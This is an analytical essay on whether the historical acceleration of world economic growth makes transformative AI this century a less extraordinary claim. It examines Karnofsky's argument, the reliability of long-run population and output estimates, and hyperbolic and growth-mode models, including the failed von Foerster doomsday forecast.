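# The unusual growth of the modern economy as an answer to doubts about transformative AI

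## What the argument says and the doubts it answers

The argument from unusual growth is a reply to a common doubt about artificial intelligence (AI). Some forecasters expect AI to change the world this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Skeptics object that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for generations, so a forecast of change far faster than anyone alive has seen needs extraordinary evidence. The reply is that growth of a few percent a year is itself extraordinary. For most of the last ten thousand years the economy took centuries or millennia to double, and it now doubles in a few decades. People who live in such a period have little basis for dismissing another great change as abnormal.

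Holden Karnofsky made this reply well known in July and August 2021, in a series of blog posts called *The Most Important Century*. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI among other causes. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he called the doubters' reaction very reasonable and said it had been his own at first. Karnofsky (2016) had already given a short version of the reply in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed to agriculture and industry as two epochal changes within about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and thought it a mistake to dismiss another such change as unprecedented or impossible.

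The same 2016 post defined "transformative AI", roughly, as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. Below, the term means AI powerful enough to bring about a change at least comparable to the Industrial Revolution. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers use the term for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for something much more drastic. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the foundation's definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually means something far smaller. To show the size he had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution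 was much larger than any other on the charts, including those around the Black Death and both world wars.

### Priors, evidence and the burden of proof

One of Karnofsky's examples of a claim that sounds too wild is a founder's prediction that her start-up will be the next Google. A listener may find no flaw in the business plan and still not believe her, because almost no start-ups end up like Google. The listener is reasoning from a reference class, the set of past cases he treats as comparable. The share of successes in that class gives him a prior, the probability he assigns to the claim before considering the evidence about this particular start-up.

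Some invented numbers show how the evidence then enters. Suppose that one start-up in 100,000 becomes a giant. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the founder begins at 1 to 99,999. She now shows that her user numbers have doubled every month for a year. Suppose that half of all future giants have a year like that, and only one in a thousand of the other start-ups. Her evidence is then 500 times as probable if she is right as it is if she is wrong (0.5 divided by 0.001). That figure is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

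odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are 500 times 1/99,999, or about 1/200. The founder has produced very good evidence, but her claim is still almost certainly false. To reach even odds, she would need a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. The burden of proof here means how strong the evidence must be to raise a claim from its prior to a given probability. The saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence loosely expresses the same arithmetic.

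The founder can also dispute the reference class by saying that the listener should compare her only with start-ups that have had a year like hers. On the figures above, about one in 200 of those becomes a giant, so a further likelihood ratio of 200 is enough for even odds. This is 500 times smaller than the ratio she needed when starting from the wider class, although she has added no new facts. She has used her user numbers to choose the narrower class. She would get the same answer by using them as evidence within the wider class, but if she does both, she counts them twice.

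No formula determines the right reference class, but the choice affects how much evidence a claim needs. A claim that starts at 1% needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds, while one that starts at 10% needs a ratio of 9. The argument from unusual growth is meant to change the reference class from which people take their prior about transformative AI.

### The two charts and the reply

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky contrasts two charts of the size of the world economy. The first, which he calls "Business As Usual", begins in about 1950 and has a logarithmic vertical axis, so steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. The economy's path since 1950 looks straight, and a dotted line extends it into the future at the same slope. The chart fits how recent decades felt to people who lived through them. Karnofsky remarks that daily life in 2019 was much like 2018, noticeably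 different from 2010, and hugely but not crazily different from 1980.

The other chart begins in 5000 BC. Its jagged line steepens until it is almost vertical. Several dotted lines extend from its end, instead of one, because Karnofsky sees at least three possible futures: growth peters out, growth accelerates further, or a catastrophe wrecks the economy. He says these projections are rough and meant to be suggestive. Both charts use the same estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy in a year, adjusted for inflation. "Business As Usual" is the last hundredth of the longer chart, enlarged.

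The estimates in the longer chart come from Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. In 1990 dollars, world output rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $741 billion in 1820, just under nine doublings in almost 12,000 years. By 2019 it had reached $73.6 trillion, between six and seven more doublings in 199 years. The early numbers are very uncertain, as Davidson (2021) stresses in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, but he still thinks it clear that growth in the distant past was much slower.

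Karnofsky does not number his premises. Laid out in steps, the reply is roughly this:

1. Growth today is far above the historical norm. The economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, out of thousands of years of civilisation.
2. The doubter's sense of how fast the world changes comes from those two centuries, or only from the decades since 1950. That is a small slice of the record, and an untypical one.
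3. Over the whole record the pace of growth has changed enormously, and mostly upward.
4. For a claim about change on this scale, the whole record is a better reference class than the recent slice.
5. Therefore the claim that AI will bring another very large change this century is not extraordinary. It needs good evidence, but not extraordinary evidence.

Davidson, who worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, defends the move from the third step to the fifth by appealing to humility. Economists living a thousand years ago would have seen output grow very slowly, and they probably could not have pictured the industrial processes that would later double it every thirty years. If they had concluded that such growth was impossible because they could not imagine what would produce it, they would have been wrong. Economists today who cannot picture a further tenfold increase in growth may be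 in the same position.

The appeal has some force against anyone who treats 3% growth as a law of nature, but much less against someone who merely thinks another jump unlikely. In the 2016 version of the argument, two epochal changes in about a hundred centuries make a third possible. But a simple count gives about one change every fifty centuries, or a prior near 2% for any given century. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49 would raise that to even odds, which is a far lighter burden than the founder's but still a real one. A defender would answer that the simple count ignores premise 1, because a century that already changes this fast is not a random draw from the hundred. Much of the dispute is about how strong that answer is.

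Karnofsky makes both weaker and stronger claims for the growth record. He says he offers the projection of past acceleration more as a perspective on the burden of proof than as his main forecast. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he described the series as a chain of claims about future technology and AI, and brought in the growth charts last, for listeners who find it all too crazy. Used this way, the charts only have to remove an objection. But he also writes that there are reasons to think transformative AI, "or something equally momentous", somewhat likely this century before one examines AI at all, and that claim needs more support from the charts. A critical essay on the series, *The Wild and Wacky Claims of Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"*, disputes this stronger claim. It argues that Karnofsky never shows why transformative AI is more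 likely in a fast-growing century, but establishes that the times are special and then treats unlikely things in general as more likely. I think this objection is sound against the stronger claim.

It does not affect the weaker version, in which the record shows only that a few generations of steady growth are poor grounds for ruling out a great change.

### Three doubts that people run together

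"That's too wild" can express several different worries, and the growth record is relevant to them in very different degrees.

Of these worries, the argument fits the one about pace. Karnofsky notes that the economy has grown a few percent a year for over 200 years, while the AI he has in mind, which could automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology, might imply growth of 100% a year or more. The chart starting in 5000 BCE directly answers the objection that "the world has never changed its pace like that", because it shows that the pace has changed by a large factor before. But the worry is also that growth ought to be picking up already if an explosion were on its way, and Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that it was stagnating in the richest countries. He conceded that this made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. Davidson replies that 120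 years of constant or slowing growth in the leading economies cannot confidently exclude a later rise. Growth seems to have increased between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, slowed for the next thousand years, and then picked up again. That is a fair reason to keep the possibility open, though it doesn't indicate when a rise would come.

Another doubt is that any single century is unlikely to be the one in which everything changes, because there have been many centuries and there may be many more. Karnofsky says this comes close to his own biggest past hesitation. The growth record partly answers it. By his account, the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, so this century is clearly not average, and a prior that treats all centuries alike leaves out that evidence. But a century can have unusual growth without being the decisive one, and how much unusual growth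 raises the chance that a century is decisive depends on how one counts the centuries.

Another doubt is that enthusiasts have oversold AI before. Growth charts can't resolve it because they contain no information about how well AI researchers predict their own field. Someone could accept every premise above and still distrust the latest forecast because earlier ones failed. Karnofsky therefore responds with separate evidence, a review of past AI predictions.

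### Three claims, and the one to test

The conclusions people draw from the argument need the same care. These are that economic growth will accelerate again, that transformative AI will arrive this century and, most boldly, that this will be the most important century in human history.

Either faster growth or transformative AI could occur without the other. Karnofsky says digital people, which are computer simulations of human minds, could also set off a growth explosion. His 2016 definition of transformative AI includes AI that transforms the world through surveillance or autonomous weapons, which need not raise output much. Some definitions do require faster growth. Davidson reports that his colleague Ajeya Cotra uses "transformative AI" for AI that drives world growth to about 20–30% a year. On her definition, strong evidence that growth will stay near 3% until 2100 would rule out transformative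 AI, which is why Davidson could investigate the "extraordinary claim" through economics. If transformative AI is instead defined by comparison with the Industrial Revolution, the same evidence would count against it but not rule it out.

Readers who commented on Karnofsky's post also pointed out that transformative AI could arrive this century without making it the most important century. Even if AI brings a revolution as big as the industrial one, several more of that size might follow in later centuries, and one of those might matter more. One commenter thought that the number of future revolutions could change the odds of the "most important" claim by a factor of ten, with little effect on what anyone should do now. Karnofsky agreed that the two claims differ. The bolder claim, as he means it, involves a world in which humans as we know them are no longer the main force in events, and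 perhaps stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. One objection in the critical essay is that he gives no criterion for comparing the importance of two centuries, so nobody can say exactly what would show him wrong.

The claim to test, then, is that transformative AI will arrive this century. This is less exact than a claim about growth rates, and people in 2100 may still disagree about whether it came true. But they will be able to compare AI's effects with those of the Industrial Revolution.

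## What the long-run record of economic growth shows

The reply to doubts about transformative AI starts from the claim that economic growth today is far above the historical norm. For the last two centuries, economists can check that claim against tax records, trade statistics and, later, national accounts. For the ten thousand years before that, they rely mostly on estimates that twentieth-century scholars made for populations that kept no accounts. The argument depends much more on some of these estimates than on others.

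Gross world product is population multiplied by output per person, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. The balance between the two changed around 1820. The economic historian Angus Maddison wrote in *The World Economy* (2003) that growth before then was "largely extensive", meaning that it mostly increased the number of people rather than their incomes. According to a summary of his figures on the website for the OECD's *The World Economy*, population rose fourfold between 1000 and 1820, while income per person rose by only about half. After 1820, people became much richer as well as more numerous. *The Maddison Project* (2024), the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's announcement of the newest release of the database that continues Maddison's work, reports that output per person rose 1,271% from 1820 to 2020, or almost fourteenfold. World population rose somewhat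 less than eightfold over the past 200 years, according to the website HumanProgress.

### Growth by era

For the oldest periods the record consists almost entirely of population estimates. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a series that goes back a million years. Another economist, Brad DeLong, summarised it in a paper excerpted by Equitable Growth. Kremer's series puts the population at perhaps 125,000 in one million BC, 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 425 million in 1500 and 2.5 billion in 1950. To estimate output, Roodman multiplies the 4 million by $400 a year each, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, which gives his starting value of $1.6 billion. Newberry (2023) reviewed these series and the assumptions behind them in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*

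The rates below follow from these sources by compound growth. Years in brackets mark estimates that do not match the era exactly.

| Era | World output, % a year | Population, % a year | Output per person, % a year | Source | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, to 10,000 BC | about the same as population | under 0.001 | about 0, by assumption | Equitable Growth | Very little: a guess at the order of magnitude |
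| Farming, 10,000 BC to 1500 | about 0.04 | about 0.04 | close to 0, largely by assumption | Roodman; Equitable Growth | The average is fairly safe, the path within the era is not |
| 1500 to 1800 | 0.3 (1500–1820) | 0.2 (1500–1750) | 0 to 0.2 depending on the region, by assumption | HumanProgress; Equitable Growth; Newberry | Moderate for Western Europe and East Asia, low for most other regions |
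| 1800 to 1950 | 1.3 (1820 to about 1900) | 0.6 (1750–1950) | about 0.7 | HumanProgress; Equitable Growth | Medium for Western Europe from 1870, very low for most of Africa |
| Since 1950 | 3.7 (2000–2019) | 1.8 (1950 to about 2000) | about 2.5 (2000–2019) | Roodman; Equitable Growth | High: official statistics |

The farming era's growth rate of 0.04% a year means one doubling in about 1,700 years. Some summaries give a higher figure, such as Newberry's 0.1% a year for typical population growth in farming societies between 10,000 BC and 1750. That rate can only describe centuries of faster growth, not the average for the whole period. Sustained for 11,750 years, it would multiply the population more than 100,000 times, turning 4 million people into about 500 billion.

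### Where the numbers come from

There are three ways to estimate the size of a past population. Geneticists can date mutations in the living gene pool and infer when numbers expanded. Archaeologists can count remains, assuming that larger populations leave more bones, tools and pots. Newberry judges that neither method can yet produce reliable world totals over many millennia. The third way is educated guesswork, in which a scholar collects regional figures from earlier books, adjusts them using what historians know about wars, plagues and harvests, and adds them up. All six world population series he compared rely on this method.

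The long-run series also share sources. Kremer, Maddison and HYDE, a widely used database of past population and land use, all draw on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Newberry calls HYDE essentially identical to the atlas, apart from United Nations figures for recent decades and some regional additions. So when two of these series agree about the year 1000, the agreement may only reflect their shared source. McEvedy and Jones themselves drew on work from the 1940s. They wrote of their early figures that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For the time before farming, they worked partly from the density of present-day gorilla populations.

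Scholars have also criticized estimates for the last two thousand years. In 1977 the demographer John Durand graded Colin Clark's earlier estimates from A to D. Most got a D, meaning that Clark had assumed a growth rate without any specific data for that time and place. Outside China, no estimate for a date before 1750 got better than a C. Maddison found the estimates of Clark and Jean-Noël Biraben less detailed and less well documented than the atlas. Biraben wrote that he had collated published figures for each country, drawn a curve through them and "extended it into the past".

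Maddison's own early figures look similar in places. A table in his *The World Economy* shows the populations of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden all growing by exactly 0.07% a year from the year 0 to 1000. Four countries are unlikely to have matched so closely for so long, so Maddison probably applied one regional rate to all of them.

HYDE puts its own margin of error at 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BC, and also gives a second set of ranges twice as wide. These margins rest partly on judgement, and HYDE advises readers to treat them with care.

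The figures for years before 1 AD are even less well supported. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who spent a long time on premodern growth, tried to trace the sources of Kremer's numbers. As far as he could tell, the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC, which cover most of the time since farming began, all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

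Estimates of early output per person require further assumptions. Maddison assumed that output per person stayed near subsistence everywhere until 1500. For 1500 to 1820, the version of his method that DeLong reproduced assumes no growth in Asia and Africa, growth of 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and growth of 0.2% a year in Western Europe. DeLong himself measured how output per person and population growth moved together after 1820, then applied that relationship to Kremer's population figures for earlier periods. Any smooth link between population and output in DeLong's early numbers is therefore partly a product of his method.

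DeLong also published a version that multiplies output per person by four from 1800 onwards, to account for goods that nobody could buy before then. He wrote that he would be "extremely unhappy" with his present income if he could spend it only on things people already made before 1800. Newberry rejects the adjustment as openly arbitrary and doubts that today's abundance makes people as much better off as it implies. Without the adjustment, however, the standard series include goods such as antibiotics only at the price people pay for them.

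### What the newest reconstructions add

The current Maddison Project release covers 169 countries up to 2022. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2024) explains how Bolt and van Zanden built it. The main technical problem is that comparing incomes across countries requires relative prices from some year, and the choice of year changes the estimates of past incomes. Bolt and van Zanden kept Maddison's 1990 prices as the anchor for the early period and used 2011 prices only for the years after 1990. In a chapter for the OECD, they had tested a method that uses every available set of prices since 1950. It put a rather high share of countries below subsistence in the early years, which suggests the estimates were too low, since people cannot survive for long below that level.

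The release has close to 2,800 observations from before 1820, compared with the 158 Maddison worked with. Few of them come from measuring an economy directly. Tax records allow a proper estimate for England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514. For most other places, scholars use the "indirect method", inferring output per person from real wages and the share of people living in towns. In a note accompanying Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, Bolt and van Zanden warn that before 1900 no country had official statistics covering every part of its national output. Their OECD chapter grades the estimates by region. For 1820, no region gets one of the top two grades, and five of the eight get the lowest, which means the figures are based on a range of proxies. By 1950, all eight get the highest grade.

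The new data also don't change the world total before 1820, because the project publishes regional estimates only from that year. For earlier years, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, updated in July 2026, still uses the growth rates in Maddison's last personal database, from 2010. The paper *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* more than quadruples the number of estimates for the past 700 years, but only for Europe and North America.

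The new country series show that early growth was uneven. Two independent teams found that output per person in China fell by about a third during the eighteenth century and then stayed roughly level through the nineteenth. The Groningen centre concludes that there were pockets of growth before 1820 but that the world economy began to accelerate only afterwards. This is compatible with total output growing 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, already several times the farming-era average, because most of that growth came from population, while the project measures output per person.

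England has some of the best records anywhere, but recent work shows how uncertain even good estimates are. Wages are a poor guide to English technology because they rose after the Black Death due to a shortage of workers. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated productivity with a method that allows for these swings in population. They found no productivity growth between 1250 and 1600, then estimated growth of 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

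Those rates changed considerably between versions of the paper. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) gave 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, twice the later figure for almost the same years. Another draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* gave 3% up to 1760 and 6% afterwards. Every version dated the start of growth to 1600 and found that it sped up later. Since the rate for seventeenth-century England could halve in revision, a figure for the whole world in the seventh century deserves little weight.

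### What the shape of the line proves

Charts of world output often have a linear vertical axis, on which each trillion dollars takes up the same height. The line then runs flat along the bottom for thousands of years and shoots up at the right-hand edge. Any quantity that grows by a steady percentage for long enough produces this shape.

Take an economy that has always grown at the same rate and doubles every D years. If its size today is 1, its size T years ago was 2^(−T/D), and so

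share of all growth that falls in the last T years = 1 − 2^(−T/D)

An economy that grows at a steady 1% a year doubles about every 70 years, and 86% of all the growth in its history falls in the last 200. The same would be true 500 years earlier or later, so people living there at any time would see a flat past and a steep present, even though no period is special.

The same formula applies to the statement that the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history. The share exceeds one half whenever D is less than 200 years, or equivalently when growth is above about 0.35% a year. The real economy passes this threshold by a wide margin. On Roodman's figures, growth since 1820 accounts for 99% of output in 2019. But the statement would also be true of the imaginary economy above, so by itself it cannot show that the present is unusual.

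The claim that more growth happened in the last two centuries than in all earlier time is informative because it used to be false. On Kremer's figures, someone in the year 1000 could not have said this even about the previous thousand years, in which the population grew by 95 million, compared with 170 million in all the time before. For a window of two centuries, the claim seems to have become true of population only around 1850. The real economy therefore differs from the imaginary one, which grows at a constant 0.35% a year, because its growth rate was once far below that and is now far above it. This difference in growth rate is the anomaly, and the steepness of the line on a linear chart is no additional evidence for it.

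A logarithmic axis, like the one on Karnofsky's charts, removes this problem because the line bends only when the growth rate changes. But how steep the line looks still depends on how much time the chart covers. On a chart that begins in 5000 BC, the time since 1820 takes up less than 3% of the horizontal axis, so two centuries of growth at 2% look almost vertical. If the chart began in 1820, the same growth would be a gentle slope. If it began a million years ago, all of farming and industry would fit into the last 1.2%, and the farming era, with its doublings every 1,700 years, would also look almost vertical. The ratio between two growth rates is the thing to compare, because it does not depend on how the chart is drawn.

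In his post, Roodman plots the same series three times, and its apparent shape depends heavily on the axes. With linear axes it looks like a hockey stick. With a logarithmic vertical axis, a straight line fits it badly, which means the growth rate has not been constant. In the third plot he also rescales the horizontal axis, counting time backwards from 2047 and giving every tenfold step, such as the one from 10 to 100 years before that date, the same width. The data then lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions, though large events, look like what he calls "gentle ripples". Whether that line describes history well depends on how it compares with rival curves.

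### Counting discoveries

Karnofsky argues that advances in science and technology are also concentrated in recent centuries. In Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which begins in 4 million BC, 553 of the 654 pages deal with the time after 1500. He also mentions a dataset that ranks historical figures by their coverage in reference works. It starts in 800 BC and has over ten times as many science entries after 1500 as before.

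He concedes that works like these may be biased towards the recent past. Most records of older discoveries have been lost. Asimov also wrote for modern readers and mostly used their definition of science. His entries vary in importance, from fire and religion early in the book to Halley's comet near the end, and giving them space in proportion to their importance would change the page counts.

Even if we take the page count at face value, the arithmetic of the last section applies to it. The book ends in the late 1980s, so 85% of it covers about 490 years. If the rate of discovery had always doubled every 180 years, those years would have the same share of discoveries without any change in the growth rate. Karnofsky also points out that economic growth has a similar pattern, but if the count needs that support, it isn't separate evidence. He is probably right that people discovered more in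 the last five centuries than in the several million years before, but the page count does little to show how much faster discovery has become.

### What survives the bad data

Modern growth is far faster than premodern growth even if the early estimates are badly wrong, because an error in a level has little effect on a growth rate averaged over thousands of years. If the population in 10,000 BC was five times smaller or five times larger than Kremer's 4 million, average growth up to 1500 was 0.05% or 0.03% a year instead of 0.04%. If people in 1500 were also twice as rich as the first farmers, that adds another 0.006 of a percentage point. World output has grown about 2.3% a year since 1820, or about 2% if the true figure for 1820 was double Maddison's. Even with all the errors that would narrow the gap, modern growth is more than thirty times as fast as the farming-era average.

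Long averages can hide short bursts, but the farming era is unlikely to have had more than one burst of growth like that of the last two centuries. Parts of the world may have done well for a while, and Newberry puts the top of the range for population growth in that era at 0.5% a year. But growth of 2% a year for 200 years multiplies an economy by about 52, and the population grew only about 106-fold in the entire farming era. Two such bursts would have far exceeded that total unless a collapse wiped out the gains, and a worldwide collapse on that scale would probably have left traces.

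Some evidence for the shift from foraging to farming does not depend on the atlas or later work based on it. Newberry cites archaeological evidence that births rose sharply after people took up farming, and a genetic study that found population grew about five times faster than in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. The shift appears in population, and so in total output, but not in output per person, where Newberry finds a single transition, around 1800. Karnofsky's 2016 count of two epochal changes therefore holds for the size of the economy but not for living standards.

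The population data are too uncertain to establish a steady acceleration in growth before about 1500. On Kremer's figures, population growth seems to rise within the farming era, from 0.04% a year before the year 1 to 0.06% between then and 1500. But the population in the year 1 could have been 255 million rather than 170 million, a 50% difference that is well inside HYDE's 75% margin of error. In that case, growth before the year 1 is still about 0.04% a year, but growth afterwards drops to 0.03%, a slight slowdown. A commenter who wrote a long reply to Garfinkel's post accepted that an error of this size is enough to undo the result, despite otherwise disagreeing with Garfinkel about which curve fits history best.

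The standard sources do differ by that much. Maddison estimates that world population grew by a sixth in the first millennium, while Kremer estimates that it grew by more than half. Garfinkel concluded that economists know little about premodern growth rates, and that the data contain almost no evidence that the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend. Because the figure for the year 1 is in doubt and those before 400 BC are based on one paragraph, the farming era has only one usable growth rate, which is not enough to show a trend.

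## Three ways to describe the rise in growth

Modern growth is more than thirty times as fast as the farming-era average, but people who accept that figure disagree about how the rise happened. Growth may have sped up continuously as the economy got bigger. It may have jumped twice, once with farming and once with industry, and stayed roughly steady in between. Or it may have risen once, around the Industrial Revolution, and now be levelling off or declining. Each description implies a different chance of another acceleration.

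### Continuous acceleration

The simplest model of continuous acceleration makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy. If Y is output and a and b are constants,

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. When b is zero, the economy grows at a constant percentage rate, which is ordinary exponential growth. When b is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. With b = 0.5, for example, the growth rate doubles every time the economy quadruples.

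An economy like this reaches infinite size at a finite date, a pattern known as hyperbolic growth. To find the date, follow the quantity Y^(−b), which shrinks to zero as Y goes to infinity. Under the equation it falls by the same amount, ab, every year, so it reaches zero after Y^(−b)/(ab) years, where Y is today's output. Since today's growth rate is aY^b, this simplifies to

years until infinite output = 1 / (b × current growth rate)

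With b = 0.5 and initial growth of 3% a year, the economy would become infinitely large in 67 years. It would take about 20 years to double, then 14, then 10. Each doubling would take 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into the 67 years.

The date depends heavily on b. At the same 3% growth, it is 33 years away if b = 1 and 333 years away if b = 0.1. Kremer estimated b at 1.22, using population up to 1960. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated it at 0.55 for output since 10,000 BC, with a standard error of 0.05. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reported a range from about −0.2 to 0.5 using only population data up to 1700. That range includes zero, so much of the evidence for acceleration comes from the last three centuries.

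Roodman's model also adds a random shock at every moment, so a plague or an early invention affects everything that follows. In Roodman's blog post, twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC differ by thousands of years. One explodes by 3000 BC, while others have not exploded by AD 5000. Across 10,000 such runs, actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles. When he starts the simulation from the actual 2019 level, output in the median run reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. If the equation is right, the chance of never exploding is 1 in 10^69. Roodman called the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen, but added that this distinction was worth little.

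He also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to one date and then checking where the next observation fell in the range it predicted. If the model were correct, the fourteen resulting percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no runs of high or low values. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from the data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, although by then the fitted data included earlier industrial growth. The last four observations, all since 1990, were at low percentiles. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern implies.

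By the formula above, a curve with b = 0.55 reaches infinity in 2047 only if growth in 2019 was about 6.5% a year. World output grew 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, which gives a date near 2068. If growth stays at 3.7%, the date becomes a year later with each year that passes. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out the shocks and depreciation in Roodman's full model.

Roodman does not expect infinite output. The time new ideas take to spread is enough to prevent it, though output could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, simulated output exploded and then collapsed. He therefore reads the projection as a sign that the long-run path is unstable and could turn sharply up or down, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast of explosive growth by 2047.

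### The forecast for 13 November 2026

One curve of this kind has already failed as a forecast. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that if the human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they chose a Friday the 13th as a joke, but their equation was the one above, with population in place of output. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted it to 24 population estimates for the years 0 to 1958 and found a value of b close to 1.

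A historian quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) said that in the 1970s and 1980s the forecast was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts. The real population began to fall behind it around 1993. With b near 1, the curve doubles each time the time left before the predicted date halves. Starting from roughly 3 billion people in 1960, the population had to double by 1993, again by about 2010 and once more by about 2018, when it would have reached 24 billion. The predicted date has now passed, and Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports that the United Nations projects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

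The trend broke because parents began to have fewer children. Better medicine, hygiene and food production had driven the earlier growth by keeping more children alive. As death rates fell, families became smaller, and contraception and the move to cities reinforced the change. The worldwide average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman's technical paper. Roodman follows economists who think that new technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

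None of this had happened before on a world scale, so better data on earlier centuries would not have revealed it. The equation had no term for what people choose to do once they are richer and their children survive. The data also only loosely determined the doomsday date. *End of the world in 2026?* has an interactive version of the curve, and with a slightly different exponent, a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

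The failure shows that a hyperbolic curve can fit two thousand years of data, predict the next three decades well and then fail within a generation. It doesn't refute Roodman's curve for output, whose growth has slowed less than population growth.

### A series of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson notes that historians often describe particular periods by a steady percentage growth rate. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until December 2000) models world output over two million years as a combination of such periods, or growth modes, each a long era with its own typical rate. Most fast-growing industries slow down when the size of the wider economy limits them. Very occasionally, in his account, a fast-growing sector changes the economy so much that total growth speeds up to match it.

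He fitted two versions. One adds the modes together. The other, which he prefers, lets each mode either replace the previous one or work alongside it, so a transition can be sudden or gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time, preferred version | Begins to dominate | Doubling time, simple sum | Begins to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
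| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| No clear interpretation | none | none | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

In the preferred version, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson assumed that the next jump would be about as large as an earlier one. He also used the growth of animal brains before humans as a comparison. On these assumptions, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next mode.

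He called this "remarkably precise", but the precision depends on the choice of version. The simple sum splits the industrial transition into two smaller jumps, so its estimate of the next doubling time ranges from about three weeks to four years. The predicted dates vary even more. If the industrial mode lasts for as much growth as hunting or farming did, the preferred version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both of which Hanson knew had passed. Measuring the length of a mode differently gave him 2067 and 2075, and comparisons with brain growth gave 2072 and 2120.

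In the preferred version of Hanson's model, industry and the older economy should have contributed equally in 2020, making the growth rate the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year. So Hanson's model, like Roodman's, predicted faster growth by now than the actual 3.7%.

Two transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and growth in brain size is not growth in output. Hanson became more cautious as he revised the paper. The May 2000 version concluded that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, while the final version has "could see". The final abstract says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

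It is also unclear what produces the modes. Roodman objects that Hanson's equations, taken literally, imply that the beginnings of every economic revolution were already present two million years ago, each growing at its own fixed rate until it became large enough to notice. He knows of no simple equation in which the current state of the economy determines when the next jump comes. Dividing growth into eras also depends partly on how one reads a graph. Newberry finds that the population data seem to fall roughly into three parts, but warns that this need not mean anything special happened where the parts meet.

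A series of growth modes could be as extreme as continuous acceleration. If each mode were a hundred times as fast as the last, it would also end far sooner. Roodman points out that the mode after Hanson's next one could arrive within days and double the economy in seconds. Such a sequence also leads to infinite output in finite time, unless physical limits stop it first.

### One transition, then steadiness or decline

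Garfinkel proposes instead that growth since the start of farming rose only once, in the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He points out that the early data are weak, and he also gives reasons to expect a sharp break. Before industry, most people worked on the land, energy came from plants and muscles, and news travelled at the speed of a horse or a sailing ship. Few people could read, modern financial and legal institutions did not exist, and almost nobody did organised research. An economy without these obstacles might well grow much faster than any that has them.

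Modern countries provide some support for this view. Their growth rates vary greatly, for reasons that have little to do with population size, and countries with very bad institutions have stagnated and then grown quickly after reform. Garfinkel suggests that premodern states were a little like today's worst performers, with further handicaps such as a lack of fossil fuels and artificial fertiliser. If so, growth rose because people removed these obstacles, and they can remove each one only once.

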